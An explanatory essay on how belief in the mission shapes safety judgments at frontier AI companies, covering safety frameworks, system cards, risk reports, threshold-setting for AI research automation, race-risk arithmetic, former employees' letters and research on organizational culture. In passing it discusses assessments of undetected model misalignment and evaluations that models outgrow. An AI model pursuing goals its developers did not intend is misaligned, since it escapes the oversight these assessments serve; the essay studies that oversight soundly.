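# Mission, enthusiasm and safety judgment inside AI companies

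## Who decides that an AI system is safe enough

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google DeepMind. Before such a company trains, uses or releases a new system, people inside it have to make safety judgments, which means estimating how dangerous the system is and deciding whether the danger is acceptable. Many of these people believe strongly in what their company is doing, and some took the job for that reason. Researchers and critics disagree about how this belief affects these judgments, and the disagreement is hard to settle, partly because few outsiders see enough of the evidence to check them.

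A safety judgment combines an estimate of the danger with a view about how much danger to accept. In aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable level, which for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours under the US Federal Aviation Administration. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) found no AI developer that had stated such a limit. Developers set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Two employees can therefore agree on the odds of a disaster but disagree about releasing the model, and they have no written limit they can use to settle the disagreement.

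Companies publish a good deal about how they decide whether a system is safe enough. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer still defines the thresholds. A system card, published with a model, reports the company's tests and the safety conclusions it drew from them. A risk report is a company's written argument that the overall risk from its systems is acceptable. Anthropic introduced risk reports in 2026 and publishes one every three to six months.

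### The steps of a decision

Anthropic published a fairly full record of one safety judgment when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff first tested several snapshots from different points in training, including some that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They counted the best score any snapshot achieved, which is a cautious rule. But testers still choose the tasks and decide how hard to push the model. On one task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as with the standard one.

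Staff then had to judge what the results implied about a real attack. In a trial on biological weapons risk, people who used Opus 4.6 got slightly less help than others had got from its predecessor, and critical errors still made their protocols unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the next biological threshold, but acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty" because it knew little about who might attempt a biological attack or which abilities they lacked.

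The teams that ran the tests wrote up their findings, and a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticized the write-up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety framework, received both documents and made the final decision.

Risk reports go through much the same process under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. Most of the conclusions are expressed in words rather than numbers, so someone has to choose the wording for each likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its August 2026 edition, assesses misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its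 developers did not intend, through eight numbered claims. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that staff have failed to notice is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

The chief executive and the officer normally make the decision and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. They need the approval of the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' systems already pose.

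OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. According to Goryachev, a blogger who relays a Financial Times report, OpenAI dissolved its dedicated Preparedness team in August 2026 and spread the testing that supplies the group's evidence across other teams.

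Outside review is mostly optional. Anthropic commits to one when a risk report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold. The Trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on these documents, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and thought it should next time.

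### Why discretion grows as models improve

Companies try to limit discretion by fixing thresholds in advance. This works well while models are weak, because the early tests are "rule-out" tests, which use tasks much easier than the dangerous ability they stand for. If a model cannot solve short programming problems, it cannot replace a researcher, and anyone who reads the score will agree. A pass is much less informative, because a model that solves the short problems might still fail on a project that lasts a month. Once a model passes, people have to judge whether it has the dangerous ability.

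When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The model beat most of the marks Anthropic had set on short tasks, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy changes that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In cybersecurity, where the framework had no formal threshold, the model solved almost all of a standard set of hacking problems, and the company's tests stopped giving a useful signal. Staff were also short of time and used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the testing software and analyze results. Anthropic warned that teams under such pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

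Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold in more numerical terms. A model now crosses it if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. To apply the second condition, staff must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. METR spent 11 weeks on the problem in 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. The threshold of 2 is within that range, so analysts working in good faith from the same data could disagree about whether it has been crossed.

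Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's decisions about such thresholds "a function of vibes", but adds that most of them turn out well. That seems a fair description of the problem. Wide discretion does not make a judgment wrong, but it leaves room for people to be influenced by what they would like to be true.

### How belief could reach the judgment

An advocate is someone who argues for a project, inside or outside the organization, or whose standing depends on its going ahead. Many of the people in the process above are advocates, and the chief executive, who has the final say, certainly is. The usual worry about advocates is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants, usually without noticing. Unlike liars, people who reason this way sincerely believe their conclusion, so asking them whether they are biased reveals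 little.

"Enthusiasm" covers several influences that should be considered separately. One is morale, the energy and fellow feeling people have at work. A tester with high morale may interpret an ambiguous result favorably, or hesitate to delay a launch that friends have spent months preparing. But the tester may also trust those friends enough to bring them bad news early.

A mission narrative is the story an organization tells about why its work matters to the world and why it should be the one to do it. It mainly affects how much danger people will accept. In its framework, for example, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others pressed on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anyone who accepts this argument will count delay as a danger too. When Anthropic justifies going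 ahead by comparison with its rivals, its risk report must also cover the benefits of doing so, including "considerations related to our mission". The argument about pausing may well be correct, but it allows the same test results to justify more when the company judging them considers itself one of the responsible developers.

An executive who has told legislators, customers and investors that the company is careful has a personal stake in the next test results, because bad ones could damage the executive's reputation. The executive may privately accept a bad result but soften the published wording, or may come to believe the company is careful after saying so often enough. A published document alone will seldom show which of these failures occurred.

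Safety culture is separate from all of these. It is the shared habits and values that determine how an organization notices, reports and acts on danger. A cheerful, committed workforce can have a poor safety culture if nobody wants to be the one who delays the launch. Safety culture can also be good where morale is low, if reports reach someone who acts on them.

Some of these influences can push staff toward alarm rather than leniency. If a company exists to protect the world from dangerous AI, its staff may be quick to see danger, and a frightening model also makes the company look important. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company also thought its own arguments "likely still support" the lower label, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran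 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Some readers will see this as prudence and others as alarm. Too much leniency can put a dangerous system into use, while too much alarm can hold back a useful one and teach people to ignore warnings.

### Detecting distortion when the true risk is unknown

Nobody knows the true probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. But there are indirect ways to find out whether people's beliefs are biasing their estimates.

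One way to check staff's judgment of safety is to compare their forecasts with outcomes. If staff give a 10 percent chance to each of 50 separate mishaps, about five should happen. If fifteen happen, staff underrate the danger, and if none do, they probably overrate it. The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, so researchers have to use forecasts of smaller events, such as whether outsiders will break a safeguard within a month, and assume that accuracy on those carries over to catastrophes. The forecasts must also be numerical, because a label such as "very low" can't be scored until someone says what probability it stands for.

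Experimenters can also assign people at random to different sides of a dispute and show everyone the same evidence. If the assignment has no effect, the two groups should give nearly the same average estimate in a large enough experiment. If each group leans toward its own side, the assignment caused the gap, and psychologists call this an allegiance effect. Experimenters can detect it without knowing the right answer, but then they can't tell which group is closer to that answer. The finding is harder to apply to AI companies because people choose their employers. A difference between employees and outsiders may reflect who applies for the job as much as what the job does to them.

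The remaining approach is to compare insiders with independent reviewers who see the same evidence. The best current example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers read a private version of the August 2026 report and other unpublished data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

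Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private text, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Insiders and reviewers were therefore closer than the public wording suggested. At least in this case, the larger gap was between what staff thought and what the company published, and motivated reasoning would not explain that very well.

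Comparisons of this kind are limited because reviewers have their own loyalties and may miss things that insiders know from daily work. Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. The METR colleagues who had seen the private data were less certain. Other outsiders cannot easily settle the point. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence was ambiguous anyway.

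Observers hold four main views on how belief in the mission affects safety judgment at these companies. Some argue that it makes staff lenient, because they want the project to go ahead. Others think that a shared commitment to safety keeps staff careful and gives them grounds to object. A third group thinks that money, rivalry and routine shape safety decisions far more than anyone's convictions do. Some critics believe that a safety mission leads a company to exaggerate how dangerous its systems are.

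## The view that belief in the mission makes people lenient

Several people who think belief in the mission makes staff lenient once believed in it themselves. Shaya Zarkesh makes the fullest case in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off, and published the letter in November.

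He attributes the leniency to his former colleagues' good will and doesn't accuse them of greed or bad faith. He thinks Anthropic selects altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world.

### How caution becomes a reason to hurry

The argument begins with the belief that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that the world is therefore safer while it leads. People who believe this also see delay as a danger, as the company does in its own case against pausing alone. Zarkesh writes that he gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let the company fall behind.

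The belief also affects how staff see their competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so each sign that OpenAI or Google has become more careful weakens that justification. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Zarkesh also writes that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Individuals feel this too, because someone who took the job to do good will find it very uncomfortable to consider that the work may have done harm.

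The argument is almost entirely about how much danger staff will accept. It doesn't require anyone to misread a test result. Staff can think AI is terribly dangerous and still approve the next model. In fact, the more they fear the technology, the more they care who builds it.

Amodei's own estimates fit this pattern. In a 2022 memo to staff, he gave a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would destroy or permanently stunt humanity. Whatever is wrong with Anthropic's decisions, its leader did not start out thinking the danger was small. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the report by the Washington Post, which found the memo in court records.

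Jacob Coxon describes the same trap. He worked for three years on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Vesti.az's Russian-language article *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not yet absorbed how large the danger might be, while people at Anthropic understood it much better. He thought this understanding made people at Anthropic feel they had to continue, because if they did not build the most powerful systems first and as responsibly as possible, somebody else would build them.

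Zarkesh's main evidence is how Anthropic's strategy has changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. Along the way it dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

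Each change fits the argument, but it also fits other explanations. A company that had come to depend on revenue would probably have made similar changes, as would one whose staff had honestly concluded, after watching rivals go ahead anyway, that holding back achieved nothing.

The letter also lists decisions that favored safety over keeping the lead. Anthropic has embedded external evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These choices set the company back somewhat in the race, and it would not have made them if belief in the lead overrode everything else. Zarkesh claims only that the bar for such decisions is high. That claim is more plausible but harder to check, because outsiders don't see the safety measures that staff proposed and leaders turned down.

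### When a delay lowers the total risk

The argument can be written as arithmetic. Suppose the leading company will build the systems that matter, so the risk to the world is the chance that this company causes a catastrophe. Let *r* be that chance if our company leads, and *R* if its main rival does. Our company is considering a delay for extra safety work, which would cut its risk by *d* percentage points. The rival has probability *q* of taking the lead during the delay.

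Without the delay, the total risk is *r*. With the delay, it is (1 − *q*)(*r* − *d*) + *qR*. The delay therefore lowers the total risk only if

(1 − *q*)*d* > *q*(*R* − *r*).

The left side is the benefit of the safety work, multiplied by the chance that the company keeps the lead and can use it. The right side is the chance of losing the lead, multiplied by the gap between the rival's risk and the company's.

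Suppose a company's system carries a 10 percent risk, and a delay would cut that by 2 points but bring a 20 percent chance of losing the lead to a rival. The delay lowers the total risk only if the rival's risk is less than 8 points above the company's original 10 percent, since 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. If the rival's risk is really 16 percent, the delay brings the total down to 9.6 percent, and the company should wait. But if staff believe the rival's risk is 20 percent, they will calculate that waiting raises the total to 10.4 percent. Overestimating the rival's risk by four points is enough to reverse the decision, even if staff are exactly right about their own system.

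Nobody can estimate such risks to within four percentage points. Amodei's estimate in the 2022 memo spanned ten percentage points, and it covered AI development as a whole, which Amodei had studied for years. Staff know much less about what happens inside a competitor.

The chance of losing the lead matters just as much, and staff have to guess that too. For the same 2-point delay, the largest gap at which waiting still makes sense shrinks quickly as that chance rises:

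| Chance that the delay loses the lead | Gap above which the delay raises total risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 38 points |
| 10% | 18 points |
| 20% | 8 points |
| 30% | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 2 points |

Small errors can also combine. In the case where the true gap is 6 points and the company should wait, suppose staff put the gap at 7 points, the chance of losing the lead at 22 percent, and the benefit of the safety work at 1.9 points. No single error would change the decision, but together they do, because the right side becomes 1.54 and the left side 1.48. An employee who would like to go ahead needs only to lean slightly the same way on all three estimates, and a reviewer who checked each one separately would find nothing unreasonable.

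The same formula can also support the believers. If the rival really is 15 points more dangerous, the 2-point delay adds an expected 3 points of risk and removes 1.6, so the company is right to press on. The arithmetic therefore can't show that Anthropic has been too lenient. The decision depends on how much more dangerous the rival is, which is the quantity staff know least about and have most reason to exaggerate.

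The formula also leaves out two things Zarkesh thinks are important. One is that the leader's progress makes everyone hurry. He believes Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers stronger models to distill (that is, to use their outputs to train other models), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. If this effect adds even half a point of risk, the gap needed to justify pressing ahead in the example rises from 8 points to 10.5.

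The calculation also leaves out how rivals might respond. If they agreed to slow down too, the chance of losing the lead would fall toward zero and the gap would hardly matter. But a company that thinks its rivals are reckless will also doubt that they would keep an agreement. Distrust therefore makes losing the lead look worse and also makes an agreement, the best way to keep the lead during a delay, look unreliable.

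OpenAI recently gave Anthropic's staff some good news of this kind to interpret when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which leading companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh regards this as an olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, he criticized an essay by Amodei for giving the disclosure only one sentence and urged the two companies' chief executives to talk more.

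One sentence in an essay is weak evidence of bias. Zarkesh concedes that the measure is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favor it because it suits OpenAI's competitive position. Amodei could have had those objections in mind. But Zarkesh worries that nearly any scheme for slowing down is open to reasonable objections, so a company can reject each one on its merits and never discover that it was also protecting its lead. A critic would also find this bias hard to prove.

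### Joining and belonging

A calculation this sensitive needs people who will challenge its inputs. Former Anthropic employees generally describe something subtler than a ban on objecting.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls working at Anthropic in a junior role between October 2022 and May 2023, when the office held about forty people. Before he joined, a recruiter asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as the co-founders had. He was not sure whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. At lunch one day, someone said that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just found the technology cool, and there was an awkward pause before the subject changed.

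By November he had doubts. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, but found that the company had mostly settled on automating customer support to earn revenue, so that it could raise money and train bigger models. He also didn't see how its alignment research would work on much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism, so he decided he should be more open-minded. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but wrote that the arguments were very persuasive: "I can't win any of the arguments". He concluded he needed to work harder and find better evidence.

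This is a believable account of how a doubt can disappear in a place that welcomes debate. Vendrov took losing an argument as a sign that he was wrong, when it may only have shown that his colleagues had practiced the argument more often. But his doubts were about strategy, and nobody in these scenes is shown misjudging a test or playing down a known danger. A junior employee is also often right to defer to more experienced people.

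Vendrov (2026) goes further in his companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*. He argues that the company seeks power subject to one constraint, which is that it must be able to see itself as good, or at least as no worse than Sam Altman. He thinks staff want to look good to each other and to history, and that the company has made serious sacrifices to keep the story true. If he is right, the worse staff think Altman is, the more they can do and still see themselves as no worse. This is Zarkesh's gap again, reached by a different argument. The essay is speculative in places (Vendrov openly imagines the founding scene), and he wrote it more than three years after leaving the company.

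The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current employees, for its November 2026 report. The passages quoted on Slashdot describe much the same self-image, with a shared belief that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world. An employee who left in 2026 described the attitude as "We're going to put on our capes", and said colleagues thought it responsible to gain more power because they would use it responsibly. Amodei spreads his ideas through essays, long internal messages and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that he spends up to 40 percent of his time on company culture. In *Notes on Anthropic*, Manthorpe found the culture unusually strong even by the standards of technology companies, each of which can feel like a foreign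 country.

Anthropic also selects for belief in its mission. Candidates, including those for back-office jobs, go through a "culture interview". One hiring manager, texting an unsuccessful applicant, called it "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". An applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

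That question should screen out some people who would put money before safety, so anyone worried about leniency ought to welcome it. But it tests only whether employees would give up money. Someone who would happily lose a fortune may be quite unwilling to let OpenAI take the lead, because the fortune is personal, while their own company's lead seems to protect everyone. By Zarkesh's argument, unselfish employees are the most at risk of being lenient.

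Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter is too vague to clearly support this view, though it is often read that way. Sharma worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and wrote one of the first AI safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma describes how hard it is to let values govern actions and says that people inside the organization "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma does not say what the pressures are or where they come from. They could as easily come from deadlines, customers or investors as from the mission. Sharma also praises colleagues for their willingness to make difficult decisions.

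An older case is OpenAI, where the journalist Karen Hao spent three days in 2019, soon after the company took on a profit-making arm. OpenAI's charter committed it to making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, and Hao reported at the time that the company judged staff partly on how well they had absorbed the charter. In her book about OpenAI's rise, *Empire of AI* (2025), she argues that the mission may have started as sincere idealism but became a very effective way to gather talent, money and power. She thinks it was useful partly because it was vague. Leaders could reinterpret it as circumstances changed, so it supported openness in one year and secrecy in another.

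Hao's account is relevant because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how seriously it took safety. If both companies used a noble purpose to justify moving faster, the tendency does not depend on Anthropic's particular beliefs or its leaders' personalities. But Hao writes as a critic of the whole industry, and much of her case is about the concentration of power. A leader who uses a mission to attract money and talent may also judge technical risks well.

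### Research on strong cultures and loyalty

Sociologists noticed long ago that companies can manage people through their beliefs. Gideon Kunda spent about a year in the 1980s observing engineers at a large American technology company, which he called Tech, and described them in *Engineering Culture* (1992). He used the term "normative control" for managing employees by shaping their thoughts and feelings so that they want to do what the company needs. Tech promoted its culture openly, through speeches, workshops and written accounts of its values.

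The engineers Kunda studied made fun of the company's slogans and talked cynically about its "religion", but many of them also worked to exhaustion. His study shows that people can mock a culture and still live by it, so jokes about Vision Quests or cults don't prove that Anthropic's staff have kept their distance. However, the study didn't measure the quality of the engineers' decisions, so it explains how a company wins commitment but not how commitment affects judgment.

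In *Culture as Social Control* (1996), Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman compared companies with strong cultures to religious groups and cults, and argued that all of them rely on the same ordinary psychology. Members make choices that commit them, leaders signal what matters through symbolic acts, colleagues give consistent cues about how to behave, and the group rewards people with approval as well as money. Vendrov's memoir has examples of nearly all of these. The equity pledge is a commitment, and the awkward pause at lunch is a cue. A co-founder performed a symbolic act when he wrote, the day after the company brought in a sushi chef, that the meal had set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

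O'Reilly and Chatman did not think such control was necessarily bad. It is most useful where managers cannot write rules for every situation, as with safety judgments about new AI systems. A strong culture could make staff report every anomaly or make them reluctant to delay a launch, depending on which norms the group enforces.

Research on loyalty deals more directly with conduct. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell studied unethical acts that employees carry out to benefit their employer, or "unethical pro-organizational behavior". In two studies, they asked working adults how strongly they identified with their organization and how far they agreed with six statements about what they would do for it, such as exaggerating the quality of its products to customers or concealing damaging information from the public.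 People who identified strongly with the organization were more willing to do these things when they also believed firmly in returning favors. The researchers suspected that such employees might expect the organization to reward them later.

The later studies in *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (Chen, Chen and Sheldon, 2016) are closer to the situation of AI companies. They comprised two surveys and an experiment with written scenarios, in China and the United States. Employees who identified more with their organization were more willing to act unethically on its behalf, partly through moral disengagement, which means explaining to oneself why the usual standards don't apply. The link was stronger when people thought their industry was highly competitive. The argument "if we don't, someone worse will" would work well as a reason to set the usual standards aside.

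These findings lend some support to the view that belief in the mission makes people lenient, but the survey questions are about knowingly misleading others, while Zarkesh describes people who sincerely misjudge what is best. The studies also rely largely on what participants say they would do, and surveys alone cannot show that loyalty causes the conduct. The findings are probably better evidence of how a loyal employee would word a system card than of what the employee would privately believe. Evidence on private belief has to come from experiments that randomly assign people to sides.

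### How much weight the memoirs can bear

The case against the believers relies heavily on the accounts of people who left, and they are not a fair sample. Employees who examined the same doubts and decided that Anthropic was right mostly still work there and have published less about it. Zarkesh says that few people leave the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it now has more than 5,000 employees, so a dozen unhappy departures would be weak evidence about the typical employee. They could still point to a problem among the much smaller number who make safety judgments, but neither Vendrov nor Zarkesh describes taking part in a decision to release a model.

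People who leave also have reasons to prefer one conclusion. Zarkesh writes that he did not appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left, and that hundreds of conversations with people outside made him surer that he had been right to go. He may have escaped a bias, or he may have joined a different group and taken up its opinions. Someone who has given up a job at Anthropic will find it comforting to believe that its rivals were never so bad, while someone who has stayed will find the opposite belief comforting.

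Vendrov's account is also less reliable because it depends on memory. He says that he wrote down very little at the time, that he gives the gist of conversations, and that he remembers the emotionally intense moments best. He was describing events from more than three years earlier, after the company had become famous and he had formed a theory about it. He may now remember moments of doubt more clearly than the ordinary days when an objection got a good answer.

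Confidentiality agreements keep much of the most useful evidence out of public accounts. Vendrov chose his scenes partly to respect the spirit of the agreements he had signed, which is one reason his memoir covers lunch more than safety tests. Sharma wrote two internal documents on the pressures mentioned in the letter, including one about strengthening the safety mission through transparency and accountability, but cannot share either. Readers therefore have the general complaint but not the examples they would need to judge it. The missing material could include damaging episodes or show that the complaint was minor.

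The accounts still deserve some weight. Zarkesh admits to a bias, credits Anthropic at length, and describes a mechanism specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. Vendrov and Coxon worked there in different years and different jobs, and describe a similar comparison with rivals. The three were not simply repeating a slogan, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all published within about three months of each other, during a heated public argument about the company.

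Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. This complaint doesn't fit the view that belief makes people lenient, because if the early believers were the lenient ones, adding newcomers should have strengthened that culture. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that the company remains true to its vision and has sought to create a "race to the top" on safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He was reporting other people's opinions and did not estimate how much of the danger came from belief.

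Anthropic could get better evidence by asking staff each quarter for a numerical estimate of the risk from each rival, and recording how the estimates change after a rival publishes something reassuring or has an accident. If Zarkesh is right, bad news about OpenAI should change the estimates much more than equally informative good news, and the difference should be largest among people whose projects depend most on keeping the lead.

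## The view that a shared safety mission protects judgment

Anthropic's defenders think that the unselfish employees Zarkesh worries about are the hardest to push into an unsafe release. Someone who believes that a mistake could kill everyone has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and someone who took the job for the mission should care less about a missed launch date. A shared goal can also make bad news easier to deliver, because colleagues are more likely to see a warning as help. And when staff can't get clear answers from written rules, as increasingly happens with advanced models, they have little to guide them except their values.

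Most of the evidence that a strong culture can work this way comes from older technologies that people understand much better.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which had run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. The group spent long periods aboard US Navy aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centers.

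Aircraft carrier crews land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Many of the sailors are about twenty, and turnover is so high that the ship is always training replacements. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong. In busy periods, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Similarly, when traffic built up, air traffic controllers gathered behind their busiest colleague to watch for errors, without being told to.

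Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in these organizations worry constantly about failure and treat small errors as signs of larger trouble. They distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to frontline work, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise over rank. In one story from the book, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. Commanders diverted every airborne plane to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony.

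Weick had explained earlier, in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), why shared commitment might make such habits work. Dangerous technology requires consistent decisions, which favors central control, but also fast decisions by people on the spot. A strong culture can supply both. If the sailor and the captain have absorbed the same priorities, the captain can let the sailor stop a landing and trust the sailor to have good reasons.

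The comparison is useful because AI companies also need people to use judgment in situations that no rulebook covers. But carrier crews launch and land aircraft all day and soon learn which habits work, while nobody at an AI company has seen the catastrophe they are trying to prevent. A carrier on exercises can also suspend flying for an hour and still fulfill its purpose, but at a company whose staff think that losing the lead is dangerous, a pause can seem to threaten their mission.

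### Safety culture and accident rates

Other researchers have surveyed many workplaces about their "safety climate", or how seriously employees think their managers and coworkers take safety. Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies in *Workplace Safety* (2009). Work groups with a better climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39, so differences in climate accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between groups. The correlation with individual employees' perceptions of the climate was much weaker, at −0.14, or about 2 percent of the variation.

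These figures don't show that a good climate prevents accidents, because an accident also makes people think worse of safety where they work. In another pooled analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organization's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Sharon Clarke's *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), however, found that the link held across studies only when researchers measured climate first and counted accidents afterward, as one would expect if climate affects accidents. A good climate probably prevents some accidents, but fewer than the correlation suggests.

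The surveys mostly concern falls, burns and other common injuries, and the rates of these can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, managers took improving injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe. The surveys also cover how managers deal with hazards, but seldom whether employees believe in the company's purpose. They are evidence for the value of a good safety culture, which a company could have without a grand mission.

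### Sagan on loyalty and secrecy

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case against high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used the US nuclear arsenal to test the theory against the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. The arsenal should have been an easy case for high-reliability theory, since the military had money, discipline, backup systems and an overwhelming reason to be careful, and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

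Sagan found a long series of near misses in the records. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The alarm was a safeguard, and Sagan argued that extra safeguards often create new ways for a system to fail.

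Sagan's argument about culture bears more directly on AI companies. Intense socialization gives an organization disciplined members, but it can also make them protective of its reputation. They may keep safety problems secret, disdain outside experts or cover up mistakes, which prevents the organization from learning from its errors. Sagan was describing people who cared a great deal about preventing nuclear war. If he is right, people can be deeply committed to avoiding a catastrophe and still fail to report events that nearly caused one.

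La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed these organizations could avoid all accidents, and had instead described how some of them did surprisingly well. This defense is fair, but it weakens the lesson for other companies. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so they could not show that the habits caused the success. Equally committed organizations with the same habits may have had disasters.

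### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its strategy the "race to the top". The idea is that if a company at the frontier builds AI carefully and still succeeds commercially, customers, recruits and governments will expect the same of its rivals. The strategy should also make staff who believe in it more careful, because a careless release would destroy the example they are trying to set.

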